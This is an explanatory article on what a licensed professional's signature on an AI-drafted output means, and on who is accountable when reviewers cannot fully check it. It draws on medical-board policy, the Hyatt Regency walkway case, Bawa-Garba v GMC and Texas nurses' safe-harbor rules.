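# Human sign-off and personal accountability for AI outputs that reviewers cannot fully audit

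## What is sign-off, and why can some AI outputs not be fully checked?

Human sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of an AI system's output, which allows the output to take effect. Hospitals, insurers, law firms and engineering offices rely on it to use AI while keeping a person, usually one with a professional licence, accountable for the result. Regulators and engineers often call this arrangement a "human in the loop". Its weakness is that the person who signs may be unable to check everything they approve.

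Stanford Health Care, a hospital and clinic system in California, offers a routine example. When a physician there orders a blood test, US law requires the hospital to release the raw result to the patient as soon as it is ready, and somebody then has to explain it. *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) describes a tool, built on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that drafts the explanation in plain language. A physician must read each draft and edit it where necessary before sending it to the patient. A primary care doctor may therefore open the inbox to find several messages that look finished, on cholesterol, thyroid function and a chest X-ray, each waiting for approval.

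Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, surveyed clinicians who tried a tool for drafting these explanations in early 2025. Of the 244 users, 93 replied. Among respondents, 85% found the tool easy to use, and the median estimate of time saved was 1.1 minutes per result. But 13 of the 16 written comments on accuracy were negative, and one clinician wrote that the tool skipped some important lab values for no apparent reason. A doctor can't detect such an omission from the draft alone and has to read all the lab values to find it, which is much of the work the draft should have saved. Another respondent liked the drafts best "when covering another MD's inbox", that is, when signing for a colleague's patients.

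More people accept AI in healthcare when a human reviews its output. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 53% of US adults accepted AI explaining lab results if a human does a final review, and 8% accepted it without one. For diagnosis, the shares were 47% and 3%. But a final review could take a few seconds or half an hour, and the reviewer's signature doesn't show which.

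### What a signature may mean

A doctor's signature on a document can mean at least three things: "I did this work", "I checked this work" and "I accept responsibility for this work". When a physician examines a patient and writes the letter, all three are true. Long before AI, though, people also signed work that others had done, as when a senior doctor countersigned a trainee's note or an engineer sealed drawings that a whole office had produced.

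When people sign off on work, they may be claiming to have done or checked it, which is a factual claim and may be false. They may also be accepting responsibility for it, which is a commitment that signing is generally enough to make. A doctor who signs off on forty drafts without reading any of them has still accepted responsibility for all forty.

The eCFR section *Signature manifestations*, part of the US federal rules on electronic records, requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. It covers records that drug makers and other companies keep for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It doesn't cover ordinary patient charts, so a later reader of a chart may have no way to tell whether the signer wrote the entry or checked it. This distinction matters more as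 clinicians' work changes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from decision-maker to reviewer, the person who examines an AI output before it takes effect and normally signs for it.

### The licence and the kinds of accountability

A professional licence is permission from the state to do work that the law forbids most people from doing. In the United States, state medical boards license physicians who have completed the required training and examinations to diagnose disease, prescribe drugs and operate. Software ordinarily holds no such licence, which is one reason a hospital needs a licensed person's name on what the software produces. A board that receives a complaint can investigate, hear the doctor's answer and impose a sanction. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) lists measures ranging from a letter of concern, through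 fines and compulsory retraining, to suspension or revocation of the licence.

In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) wrote that boards regulate physicians, not tools, and that the physician is therefore "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. This changes little when the hospital chose the product. In *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* (2024), the Oregon Medical Board expects licensees to be able to assess the quality of AI outputs regardless of who brought the AI into the practice. Licensing is harder to apply when no one signs off on a tool's output. In May 2026, FSMB set up a working group on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician (FSMB, 2026).

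Personal accountability means that the individual signer can face board discipline, civil liability, prosecution or loss of employment. A board can sometimes act without an injury. Inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of state boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, according to the FSMB. A patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused harm. Criminal charges are rare and usually require something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness or gross negligence. An employer can dismiss a doctor for breaking a workplace rule, within the limits of contract and employment law. If that rule concerns speed, the threat of dismissal may discourage the care that the other three threats encourage.

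*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an employer can be liable under English law. Under vicarious liability, a hospital pays for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, but the claimant must establish that the employee was at fault. The hospital also owes patients a direct duty, which it may breach by, for instance, failing to train staff on a new system. The money may come from the same account either way, but the doctor is found at fault only in the first case. Lawton and colleagues expect claimants to prefer to pursue the clinician, as the easier target. They use "liability sink" to mean a person who absorbs legal responsibility for a system's failures without having had real control over them.

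Negligence claims, and many disciplinary cases, depend on the standard of care, which is the skill and care that a reasonable member of the profession would use in the same circumstances. The standard applies to conduct, not results, so a careful doctor can miss a cancer and still meet it. FSMB warns that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation without a rationale may fall below it "no matter how positive the outcome". The standard also changes as professional practice changes, and the Oregon board expects AI to raise it. More specific rules set how much checking it requires before a signature.

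### Four obstacles to a full audit

A full audit is a check thorough enough to establish independently whether an output is right. A doctor can easily do this for a draft comment on one cholesterol value by comparing the draft with the number. For other outputs, any of four obstacles may prevent a full audit.

Volume is the most familiar reason. A reviewer may be able to check any one draft in an inbox but not have time to check them all. Review capacity is the reviewer time available in a period, divided by the time one adequate review takes. In a hypothetical case, a doctor who has an hour for results and needs three minutes for each can review 20. If 50 arrive, the other 30 wait or are sent without adequate review. AI tends to increase the number of drafts. In the Stanford pilot, 42% of respondents felt prompted to send result comments more often, and one was glad that the drafts covered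 results the clinician "often used to skip". The extra comments are probably good for patients, but they also give clinicians more to sign.

AI drafting does not reliably free up time for checking. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies, and that measured time savings were inconsistent even where clinicians felt less burdened. The remedies for having too much to check are to add reviewers, reduce the number of items, or set a rule for which items get full attention.

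Extra review time helps much less when the AI's reasoning is opaque. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious of cancer. The doctor could study the image all afternoon without learning what in it produced the warning. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while overriding it exposes the doctor to liability if the tool turns out to be right. FSMB concedes that a physician may be unable to explain such a "black box" step by step, but still expects "a reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output. FSMB also acknowledges that the algorithm may be too complex for humans to understand, in which case it is hard to see what the physician could base that interpretation on.

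A reviewer can sometimes sign off responsibly on an output without seeing how the tool produced it. Lawton and colleagues point out that doctors have long used automated readings of heart tracings without access to the inner workings. A biopsy would settle the question of the nodule, though it is invasive. Where no such test exists, the reviewer needs evidence about the tool's record on similar patients. In another of Lawton and colleagues' examples, a system recommends starting insulin, and the clinician does not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The clinician could not discover this from one patient, however carefully they examined the case, but the system's developer or its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) could measure it.

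A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to judge an AI output, even with ample time and a clear explanation. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research, published in October 2026, on some 950,000 US clinicians who used OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. They often asked about treatment outside their own specialty. Among surgeons, about 70% of queries concerned non-surgical topics, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* A surgeon who looks up a blood thinner may still know enough to judge the answer, so the figure overstates the problem. But people look things up when they know less about them, which also makes it harder for them to notice a wrong answer.

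Judging an AI tool is a separate skill from practicing medicine, and the law professor Nicholson Price (2025) doubts that most doctors have it. His *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* argues that physicians are poorly prepared for the burden and that leaving final responsibility with them misrepresents how medicine is practiced today. A legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared the arrangement to a soccer team that sends everybody off the field except the goalkeeper.

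Training or referral to a specialist can close some of these gaps, but neither helps much if the software outperforms every available reviewer. Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing people with AI improved results where people alone had outperformed the AI, and worsened them where the AI alone had outperformed people.

Finally, the evidence behind an output may be missing. Suppose an AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note saying that the patient reported no chest pain, and the clinic keeps no recording. The sentence is plausible, and only the people who were in the room can check it, from memory. AHRQ notes that people retain information better when they have generated it themselves, so doctors who rely on a scribe may remember less of the visit than if they had written the note. A colleague who was not there cannot check the sentence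 at all. Hospital discharge summaries, by contrast, can be checked against the patient's chart. MacKenzie's *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports rates of 25% for omissions, 20% for inaccuracies and 2% for invented content, based on feedback on 100 AI-drafted summaries. The remedy for the unrecorded visit is to keep a recording and give the reviewer access to it, which means storing private medical conversations.

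An extra hour a day would shrink the Stanford doctor's backlog but would not help anyone check the note from the unrecorded visit. A transcript would make that note checkable, but it would not help a surgeon judge advice on heart failure. The remedies can even work against each other, because explanations and transcripts take time to read, and overloaded reviewers lack that time. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, concludes that human oversight of medical AI works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. That seems too sweeping for the cholesterol comment but about right for the colleague who signs the scribe's note. Experiments can measure how far reviewers fall short even when they could check, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation in place of one's own judgement.

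### How many clinicians use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), a national body of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reported that 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), supports a lower figure, though the rise is still steep. In that report, 72% named at least one AI application they had brought into their practice, and the other nine points came from physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

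Many of these uses produce work that a doctor signs. In the same survey, 30% of physicians used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes, 19% for draft replies to patients' messages and 17% for help with diagnosis. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. Doctors don't sign these summaries, but the summaries may well influence what they sign later.

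Surveys from November 2026 suggest heavier use, but they asked different questions of different samples, so they can't be combined with the AMA's to show a trend. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of physicians polled by Doximity, an online network for doctors, use AI daily. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, in which 89% had used AI for work in the past year and 20% had received any formal training in it.

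AI tools are more common than employers' rules for using them. TechTarget's *GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption* covers a March 2026 poll of 355 doctors and nurses, of whom 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those aware of a policy, 22% (roughly 6% of everyone polled) knew of one that set out the respective responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, clear liability frameworks came first.

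## What must a licensed professional have done before signing?

Professional rules on signing for other people's work mostly make clear who is responsible for the result, but they are much less clear about what the signer must look at first. The US rules on trainees' scan readings, engineering drawings and court filings set no limit on how much work one person may sign for, and only the rule on anaesthesia sets a numerical limit.

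### Scan readings and anaesthesia

In a teaching hospital, a resident, who is a doctor training in a specialty after medical school, may read an X-ray and write up the findings, which a senior physician, called an attending, then signs. Under *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology* (section 415.180 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations), Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, pays for the reading only if a physician other than a resident "performed or reviewed" it. The resident can therefore do the whole reading, as long as the attending reviews it. The regulation doesn't define a review or set a minimum time for one. An earlier version required the record to show that the attending had either done the reading or gone over it with the resident, but that paragraph is now blank. The general rule was still in the Code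 in February 2026.

Medicare's practice seems stricter than the text. According to *A look at teaching physician rules* in Today's Hospitalist, an attending who signs a resident's reading must document having personally reviewed both the image and the interpretation, and must edit any findings they disagree with. If the attending's signature is the only one, Medicare assumes that the attending did the reading. Reviewing the image matters because a well-written report can still describe the scan wrongly. By the same standard, a radiologist who approves an AI-drafted report would have to open the scan, but the rule sets no minimum time for reviewing it.

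The anaesthesia rule is far more specific. It applies when a physician directs others, such as nurse anaesthetists or residents, who give the anaesthetic. For each patient, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions for payment* (section 415.110) requires the physician to examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the plan and personally take part in its most demanding stages, including, where applicable, putting the patient under and waking them. The physician must also monitor the patient at frequent intervals, stay physically available for emergencies and provide care afterwards. Qualified staff may carry out the rest of the plan. A physician may direct at most four cases at once and may not take on other work that would cause any of these duties to lapse. The physician alone must document that the conditions were met.

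The limit of four concurrent cases is a condition of payment, so a physician who directs a fifth hasn't necessarily broken the law. *Anesthesia services*, a billing manual from the insurer Priority Health, has a separate code for more than four concurrent cases, which count as "medical supervision" instead of "medical direction". *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, from the Medicare claims processor Noridian, describes direction as the category with more physician involvement. A hospital can still assign an anaesthetist more than four cases at once, but it can't bill them as medical direction.

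The anaesthesia rule is the better of the two medical models for AI because it specifies when the physician must be present. A similar rule for AI-drafted discharge summaries might require the doctor to check the medication list against the chart but let the software word the patient's history. Someone would first have to establish where errors in a summary are dangerous, whereas anaesthetists already know which parts of their own work are dangerous.

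### Seals and court filings

An engineer's seal is a personal stamp that has the legal force of a signature. US states generally require the engineer who applies it to have been in "responsible charge" of the work, meaning that they directly controlled and personally supervised it. Staff may do the calculations and draw the plans, but the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US professional body, holds that reviewing documents after others have prepared them, without having been involved in the design, doesn't amount to responsible charge.

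Missouri's courts have been more lenient. Bruce Bird, an engineer, sealed building plans that an architect had largely drafted. The licensing board tried to discipline Bird because the architect had not worked under an engineer's "immediate personal supervision", in the words of Judge Wolff's opinion in *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008). The state supreme court unanimously ruled for Bird. Before sealing the plans, Bird had reviewed them and changed them so that the city would approve them, and the court held that this fulfilled the duty to take full responsibility for their contents.

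This disagreement matters for AI because a reviewer often sees only a finished draft. On NSPE's view, an engineer who checks AI-made drawings at the end isn't in responsible charge, however good the check. On the Missouri court's view, a thorough check with corrections may be enough. The court's view seems better suited to a beam whose strength an engineer can recalculate from the drawing than to a design that rests on choices the drawing doesn't show, such as which loads to ignore.

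Lawyers certify something narrower. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and motion in a federal civil case. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe the legal arguments have a basis in law and the factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them. Juniors can do the research and drafting, but the US Supreme Court treated the signer's duty as personal and impossible to delegate in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Since a 1993 amendment to the rule, law firms ordinarily share responsibility for a violation.

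Rule 11 sets no minimum number of hours, but the committee that drafted its 1983 version wrote that a reasonable inquiry may depend on how much time the signer had. A lawyer who receives a case the day before a deadline can therefore do less than one who has had it for months. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for the best-known AI error in law, the invented citation, and a short deadline is little excuse for it because looking up a case takes minutes.

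### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Judge Smith (1988) reviewed the engineers' loss of their licences and described how a defective steel connection had passed several approvals without the calculations needed to show that it would hold.

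Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E. International, put his seal on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, ran the project. Their design hung both walkways from the same six steel rods, which ran from the atrium roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway directly below. Each walkway's connections to the rods would have carried only that walkway.

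Havens Steel, which made the steelwork, ran into fabrication problems and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The fourth-floor connections then had to carry both walkways, twice the original load. The federal National Bureau of Standards later found that the connection had 60% of the capacity required by the city's building code as first designed, and 31% as built.

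Duncan approved the change and assured an architect that it was sound, without having done all the necessary calculations. Havens then sent G.C.E. its shop drawings, the detailed plans used to make the steel parts. A G.C.E. technician checked sizes and materials and asked Duncan about the move from one rod to two. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of such connections. Duncan didn't review this one, but he and Gillum approved the drawings. Duncan later testified that Havens was supposed to design the connections. Havens had worked from drawings that bore Gillum's seal and showed connections that looked finished, and it believed the engineers had designed them.

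The engineers had one more chance when the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium. The firm checked only the roof steel, but wrote in its report that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found that both engineers had committed gross negligence, which it defined as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate to practise. The appeals court upheld all three revocations. It reversed only a finding against Gillum over the atrium check, because the board had not included that charge in its complaint.

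Duncan and Gillum argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. Judge Smith held that state law placed the duty on the engineer whose seal was on the plans, that the engineer could not delegate it, and that neither custom nor "bottom line" necessity could change this. The court also held that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because the offence was neglecting the duty. According to Structure, a magazine for structural engineers, the court faulted Gillum more as a manager than as an engineer.

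Gillum's defence resembles one that a doctor might offer about an AI product. He testified that he had no authority over Havens's employees and could not direct how they prepared their drawings, so he could not accept responsibility for what they did. The court rejected this defence. But Gillum was better placed to check the work than many reviewers of AI are, because he had the drawings, his firm had the expertise, and the missing calculation was ordinary engineering. The case establishes that a professional who could have checked the work and didn't can't shift responsibility to someone else, but it leaves open what a signer owes when no adequate check is possible.

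Gillum could also have limited what the seal covered. Missouri law made the engineer responsible for the whole project unless the engineer attached a signed statement disclaiming particular documents, and Gillum attached none. A later version of the statute, reproduced as LegalFix's *Section 327.411*, still lets an engineer specify which parts of a submission the seal authenticates. A doctor given only a single "approve" button under an AI-drafted note cannot limit their approval to parts of the note.

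### How regulators apply these duties to AI

The 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards comes close to the Missouri court's position. A physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations. The Federation expects the physician to have a rationale for following a recommendation, to document the reasons for departing from one, and to know about the tool's design and training data. Failing to apply human judgement to "any output of AI" violates a physician's duties, so checking only a sample is not enough. The policy sets no limit on how many outputs a physician may handle and no minimum time per output.

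FSMB also asks hospitals to train physicians on the tools they select, give them reports on how each tool performs, and review the tools regularly. This is sensible, but a state board could discipline a doctor for misjudging a tool while having little power over a hospital that withheld the performance report. Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, reported similar objections. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, wanted shared liability, and the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen suggested that some liability should fall on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly. State boards can adopt FSMB's policy in full, in part or not at all.

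The 2024 text remains FSMB policy and appears in FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium*, whose latest entries date from May 2026. That month, FSMB announced a working group that will reassess the policy and draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026).

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, gives more practical advice on how much to check. Under its advisory Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the verification needed depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all if they have already tested the tool by reading a smaller set in full and found its summaries accurate. For anything that goes to a court, the ABA expects the lawyer to review the output, including the citations, and correct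 errors first. The contract example shows how a lawyer could use AI on more documents than they can read, which FSMB's wording doesn't, but this depends on the remaining contracts resembling the ones the lawyer tested.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which issues advisory rulings on hypothetical cases, considered an engineer who used AI to draft a report and produce design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the designs only a high-level review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the designs, much as Duncan had failed to do with the shop drawings. It did not object to the use of AI drafting tools in itself.

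British regulators have not gone as far. In February 2026 the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the bodies that regulate UK health professionals, held a workshop on AI for regulators, patients and members of the public. Practising professionals had separate events. The workshop report, *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, April 2026), isn't guidance, but it suggests what regulators might require of someone who uses an AI tool: to be satisfied that the tool is approved for the purpose, follow the instructions for using it, examine the output for "face validity" (roughly, that it looks right), and report errors. Checking for face validity is much less demanding than a full audit, and a busy professional could do it.

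One of the workshop's scenarios shows how low a standard face validity is. A social worker with a heavy caseload uses AI to summarise a meeting with a client named Kai. The summary wrongly records that Kai was having suicidal thoughts. The social worker scans the transcript for a couple of minutes and files the summary, which triggers an urgent and distressing mental health assessment. The summary could have looked plausible to a stranger and so passed a test of face validity. Only someone who compared it with the conversation would have caught the mistake.

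Participants generally agreed that professionals are responsible for the accuracy of the records they file. But a facilitator reported that a professional under pressure from the system can be responsible for an error without deserving a sanction for it, a distinction the Missouri court did not draw. Participants also wanted employers to provide time for checking, and one group thought written guidance would help staff demand it. Smith and colleagues see the greatest danger where an employer mandates or encourages AI and staff have little power to challenge it but still carry all the responsibility.

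### How far the comparison with a trainee holds

An attending who signs for a resident relies on knowledge of the resident as well as the draft. Cottage Health's *Radiology Resident Physician Supervision Policy* calls for supervising assignments long enough for faculty to assess a resident's knowledge and skills, and tailors supervision to the individual. After some months, an attending may know that one resident reads chest X-rays well but misses small fractures, and can check that resident's wrist X-rays more closely.

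A doctor can't easily get to know an AI system in this way, because one person sees too few of its errors. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in one discharge summary out of 200. A doctor who signs ten a week would meet two or three such mistakes a year, too few to reveal that the tool does badly with, say, kidney patients, even if the doctor caught every one. A hospital that produces 1,000 a week would have about 260 a year to study. Learning a subordinate's weaknesses therefore carries over to AI, and may even work better there, but the signer benefits only if the deployer, here the hospital, tracks the errors and shares the results.

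Those results can also go out of date, because a vendor can replace the model behind a tool between one shift and the next, whereas a resident seldom changes overnight. A tool that isn't updated can cause problems too. Smith and colleagues give the example of a transcription tool that fails to recognise the name of a new drug.

Questioning works less well with software than with a resident. An attending can ask a resident why a shadow on a scan is pneumonia and learn something from a hesitant answer. A language model can answer the same question fluently whether or not its answer reflects how it reached the finding, and many image-reading tools can't answer at all. Residents also have a duty to speak up. The University of Illinois' *LO Supervision Policy* (2023) requires radiology residents to know the limits of their authority and to contact faculty when they are unsure of an interpretation.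 Software can flag uncertain cases, but the flags help only if it tends to flag the cases it gets wrong. Even a good warning is useless unless someone acts on it, as G.C.E.'s technician found.

Supervision of a medical resident is meant to end, and in October 2026 the American Medical Association proposed something similar for AI systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. The central principle of its non-binding framework, quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Unlike a newly qualified doctor, though, an AI system that earned more authority could not take over legal responsibility along with the work. In California, for instance, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, as the Medical Board of California's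 *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes.

The comparison also leaves out speed. Residents need time to read each scan, so an attending with two residents receives a limited number of readings a day. Software removes that limit, and Medicare's rule on scan readings doesn't set a numerical one to replace it.

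## Who is responsible when short staffing leaves too little time to check?

A reviewer who signs without checking because there was no time can't count on that as a defence. Depending on the profession and the place, a heavy workload may excuse a mistake, reduce the penalty, put a duty on the employer as well, or make no difference. In the Hyatt Regency case, commercial necessity did not reduce the engineer's duty. A reviewer can argue more easily from the standard of care, because it takes into account circumstances such as doing the work of three people. But a reasonable professional in that position might have stopped and called for help.

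### Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council

On 18 February 2011, six-year-old Jack Adcock came to the Leicester Royal Infirmary in England with vomiting, diarrhoea and shallow breathing. He had pneumonia, which had led to septic shock, in which the circulation fails and organs begin to shut down. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician and the most senior junior doctor on duty, first treated him for a stomach infection and dehydration. He died that evening. The Court of Appeal's *Bawa-Garba -v- GMC* (2018) recounts the day and the long dispute that followed between her and the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK.

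Bawa-Garba had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift back in an acute setting. She was covering the children's assessment unit, the emergency department and a ward. By her account at trial, she worked 12 or 13 hours without a break and without the more junior doctor who should have been helping her. Agency nurses were filling gaps in the permanent staff. The hospital's computer system failed, so the results of blood tests she ordered at about 10.45 am did not reach her until about 4.15 pm. A chest X-ray from noon showed the pneumonia, but no one told her it was ready, and she did not see it until 3 pm. She then prescribed antibiotics, which the nurses gave an hour later.

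The prosecution blamed her for several of these delays and for how she used the information she had. It argued that any competent junior doctor would have recognised from Jack's first test results, history and appearance that he was in shock. At 4.30 pm she told a consultant, the senior specialist, about the pneumonia and a high reading for inflammation, but said Jack was much improved. She raised no concerns when they spoke again two hours later. The computer failure delayed the results, but it doesn't explain why she didn't ask for help once she had them. The trial judge thought Jack's apparent improvement had falsely reassured her.

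In November 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter, which requires failings that are "truly exceptionally bad". It also convicted a nurse and acquitted the ward sister. The jurors never saw the hospital's investigation of its systems because both sides agreed to leave it out. The judge told them to set aside any feeling that the hospital was at fault, but he did consider the conditions on the unit when he gave Bawa-Garba a suspended two-year prison sentence.

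In June 2017 a medical practitioners tribunal, made up of one doctor and two lay members, suspended her registration for 12 months. It took account of failings by nurses and consultants, staff shortages, the computer failure, poor handover, patient data that was hard to get at the bedside, and the lack of a system for automatic review by a consultant. It also found that she had practised safely for almost four years since Jack's death. It counted against her that her failings had gone on for hours and that she had neither reassessed Jack after her first diagnosis nor sought help from senior consultants.

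The GMC appealed to have her struck off the medical register, and in January 2018 the Divisional Court ordered it. Mr Justice Ouseley reasoned that the jury had heard about most of the conditions on the unit and had still found her failings truly exceptionally bad. In his view, the tribunal had used the same conditions to reach a milder verdict of its own.

In August 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. The jury had decided whether Bawa-Garba was guilty of a past offence, whereas the tribunal had to decide what would protect the public in future, including by maintaining confidence in the profession. The court also said that gross negligence covers a range of culpability, as the range of sentences for it shows. A tribunal can therefore accept that a doctor's failings were truly exceptionally bad and still place them at the lower end of that range. The sentencing judge had weighed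 the hospital's failings when choosing a penalty, and the tribunal could do the same. The court added that serious harm to a patient does not create a presumption of erasure.

After this ruling, a UK tribunal may weigh short staffing and broken systems when it chooses a sanction, even if a jury has already rejected them as a defence. But the court described the hospital's failures as only of "peripheral relevance" to guilt. Bawa-Garba's manslaughter conviction stood, as did the finding that her fitness to practise was impaired. The court held that the tribunal could properly choose suspension, but it did not require every tribunal to do the same. The hospital was not a party, so the ruling did not require it to staff the unit better.

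Seeking help is especially important for a doctor with too many AI drafts to read, because a tribunal is likely to treat a reviewer who told a senior colleague about the backlog more leniently than one who kept signing and said nothing.

### Safe harbor for nurses in Texas

Bawa-Garba's staffing argument came after a child had died, but a nurse in Texas can raise the same argument before starting work, through a procedure called safe harbor. It protects nurses' licences and jobs when they object in time to an unsafe assignment. Nurses can use it when an employer asks for something they believe would violate a duty to a patient. The Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) defines that duty to include administrative decisions that directly affect a nurse's ability to fulfil it, so a nurse can object to the number of patients on a shift as well as to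 an improper order. The procedure is available at employers that must have a nursing peer review committee, generally those with eight or more nurses, according to the Texas Board of Nursing.

The Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020) explains that a nurse must invoke safe harbor before doing the work. The nurse can do so when the supervisor makes the assignment, when the nurse refuses it, or when it changes so much that the nurse believes in good faith that patients may be harmed. A nurse who accepted 20 patients could therefore still invoke it on receiving ten more, but could not work the whole shift and wait until the next morning.

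The nurse first gives the supervisor a short written notice, called a Quick Request. Under the board's rule 217.20, it states who made the assignment, where and when, and why the nurse objects. If patients need attention at once, the nurse can object aloud, and the supervisor must write the notice. Before going home, the nurse must also write a full account, including the staff and resources available and how the assignment would breach the nurse's duty.

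In return, the board may not discipline the nurse for accepting the assignment while the committee considers it, and the employer may not dismiss, suspend or otherwise punish the nurse for asking. The Texas Occupations Code also bans retaliation against anyone who tells a nurse about the procedure. But safe harbor does not protect the nurse from a patient's lawsuit or criminal prosecution.

After objecting, the nurse may either refuse the work or do it under protest. But the nurse may not do a task, even under protest, if they lack the basic knowledge or skill to do it at a minimally competent level, or if it would be criminal or unprofessional, such as fraud or falsification in the board's examples. A nurse told to approve AI-drafted messages too fast to check them properly could invoke safe harbor and carry on. However, if approval meant certifying "I have checked this", signing unread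 drafts could amount to falsification, which safe harbor does not cover.

The peer review committee has 14 calendar days from the nurse's objection to decide who was right, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities* (2020). Nobody with authority over personnel decisions that directly affect the nurse may sit on the committee, and the supervisor who made the assignment may appear only as a witness to the facts. The nurse may attend, ask questions and make a statement. The chief nursing officer then has 48 hours to tell the nurse what the committee decided and whether the officer agrees. An officer who disagrees in good faith must record why. The nurse's protection from board discipline ends 48 hours after the nurse learns the result, but protection from the employer's retaliation has no such time limit.

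The Texas Occupations Code's *Evaluation by Committee* also requires a peer review committee to determine how far poor care resulted from the nurse's own judgement, knowledge, training or skill, and to report causes beyond the nurse's control to a patient safety committee. By contrast, the tribunal in Bawa-Garba's case could list the hospital's failings, but its task was to choose a sanction for one doctor.

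How well safe harbor works is hard to judge. The requests stay inside each hospital, and the Texas Board of Nursing tells nurses in its *SHNPR Resource* not to submit them to the board. The procedure therefore produces no statewide data on how often nurses object, how often committees agree with them or whether staffing improves afterwards. Because the deadline is 14 days, the shift is usually over before anyone rules on the request, so the nurse is protected that night but may not get extra help. The procedure covers only nurses, so a doctor in the same hospital with more AI drafts than they can check can't use it.

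### Pharmacies

Pharmacists' work is more like approving AI drafts than work on a children's unit is. Technicians or machines often prepare the medicine, the pharmacist makes the final check, and the queue is long. *Law: Danger Behind the Counter?* (Gianutsos, 2025), a review for US pharmacy staff, cites a 2022 national survey in which nearly 75% of pharmacists felt they lacked the time to do clinical work safely. One chain pharmacist told a reporter that her employer had reprimanded her for verifying prescriptions too slowly, although her extra care had caught several serious mistakes.

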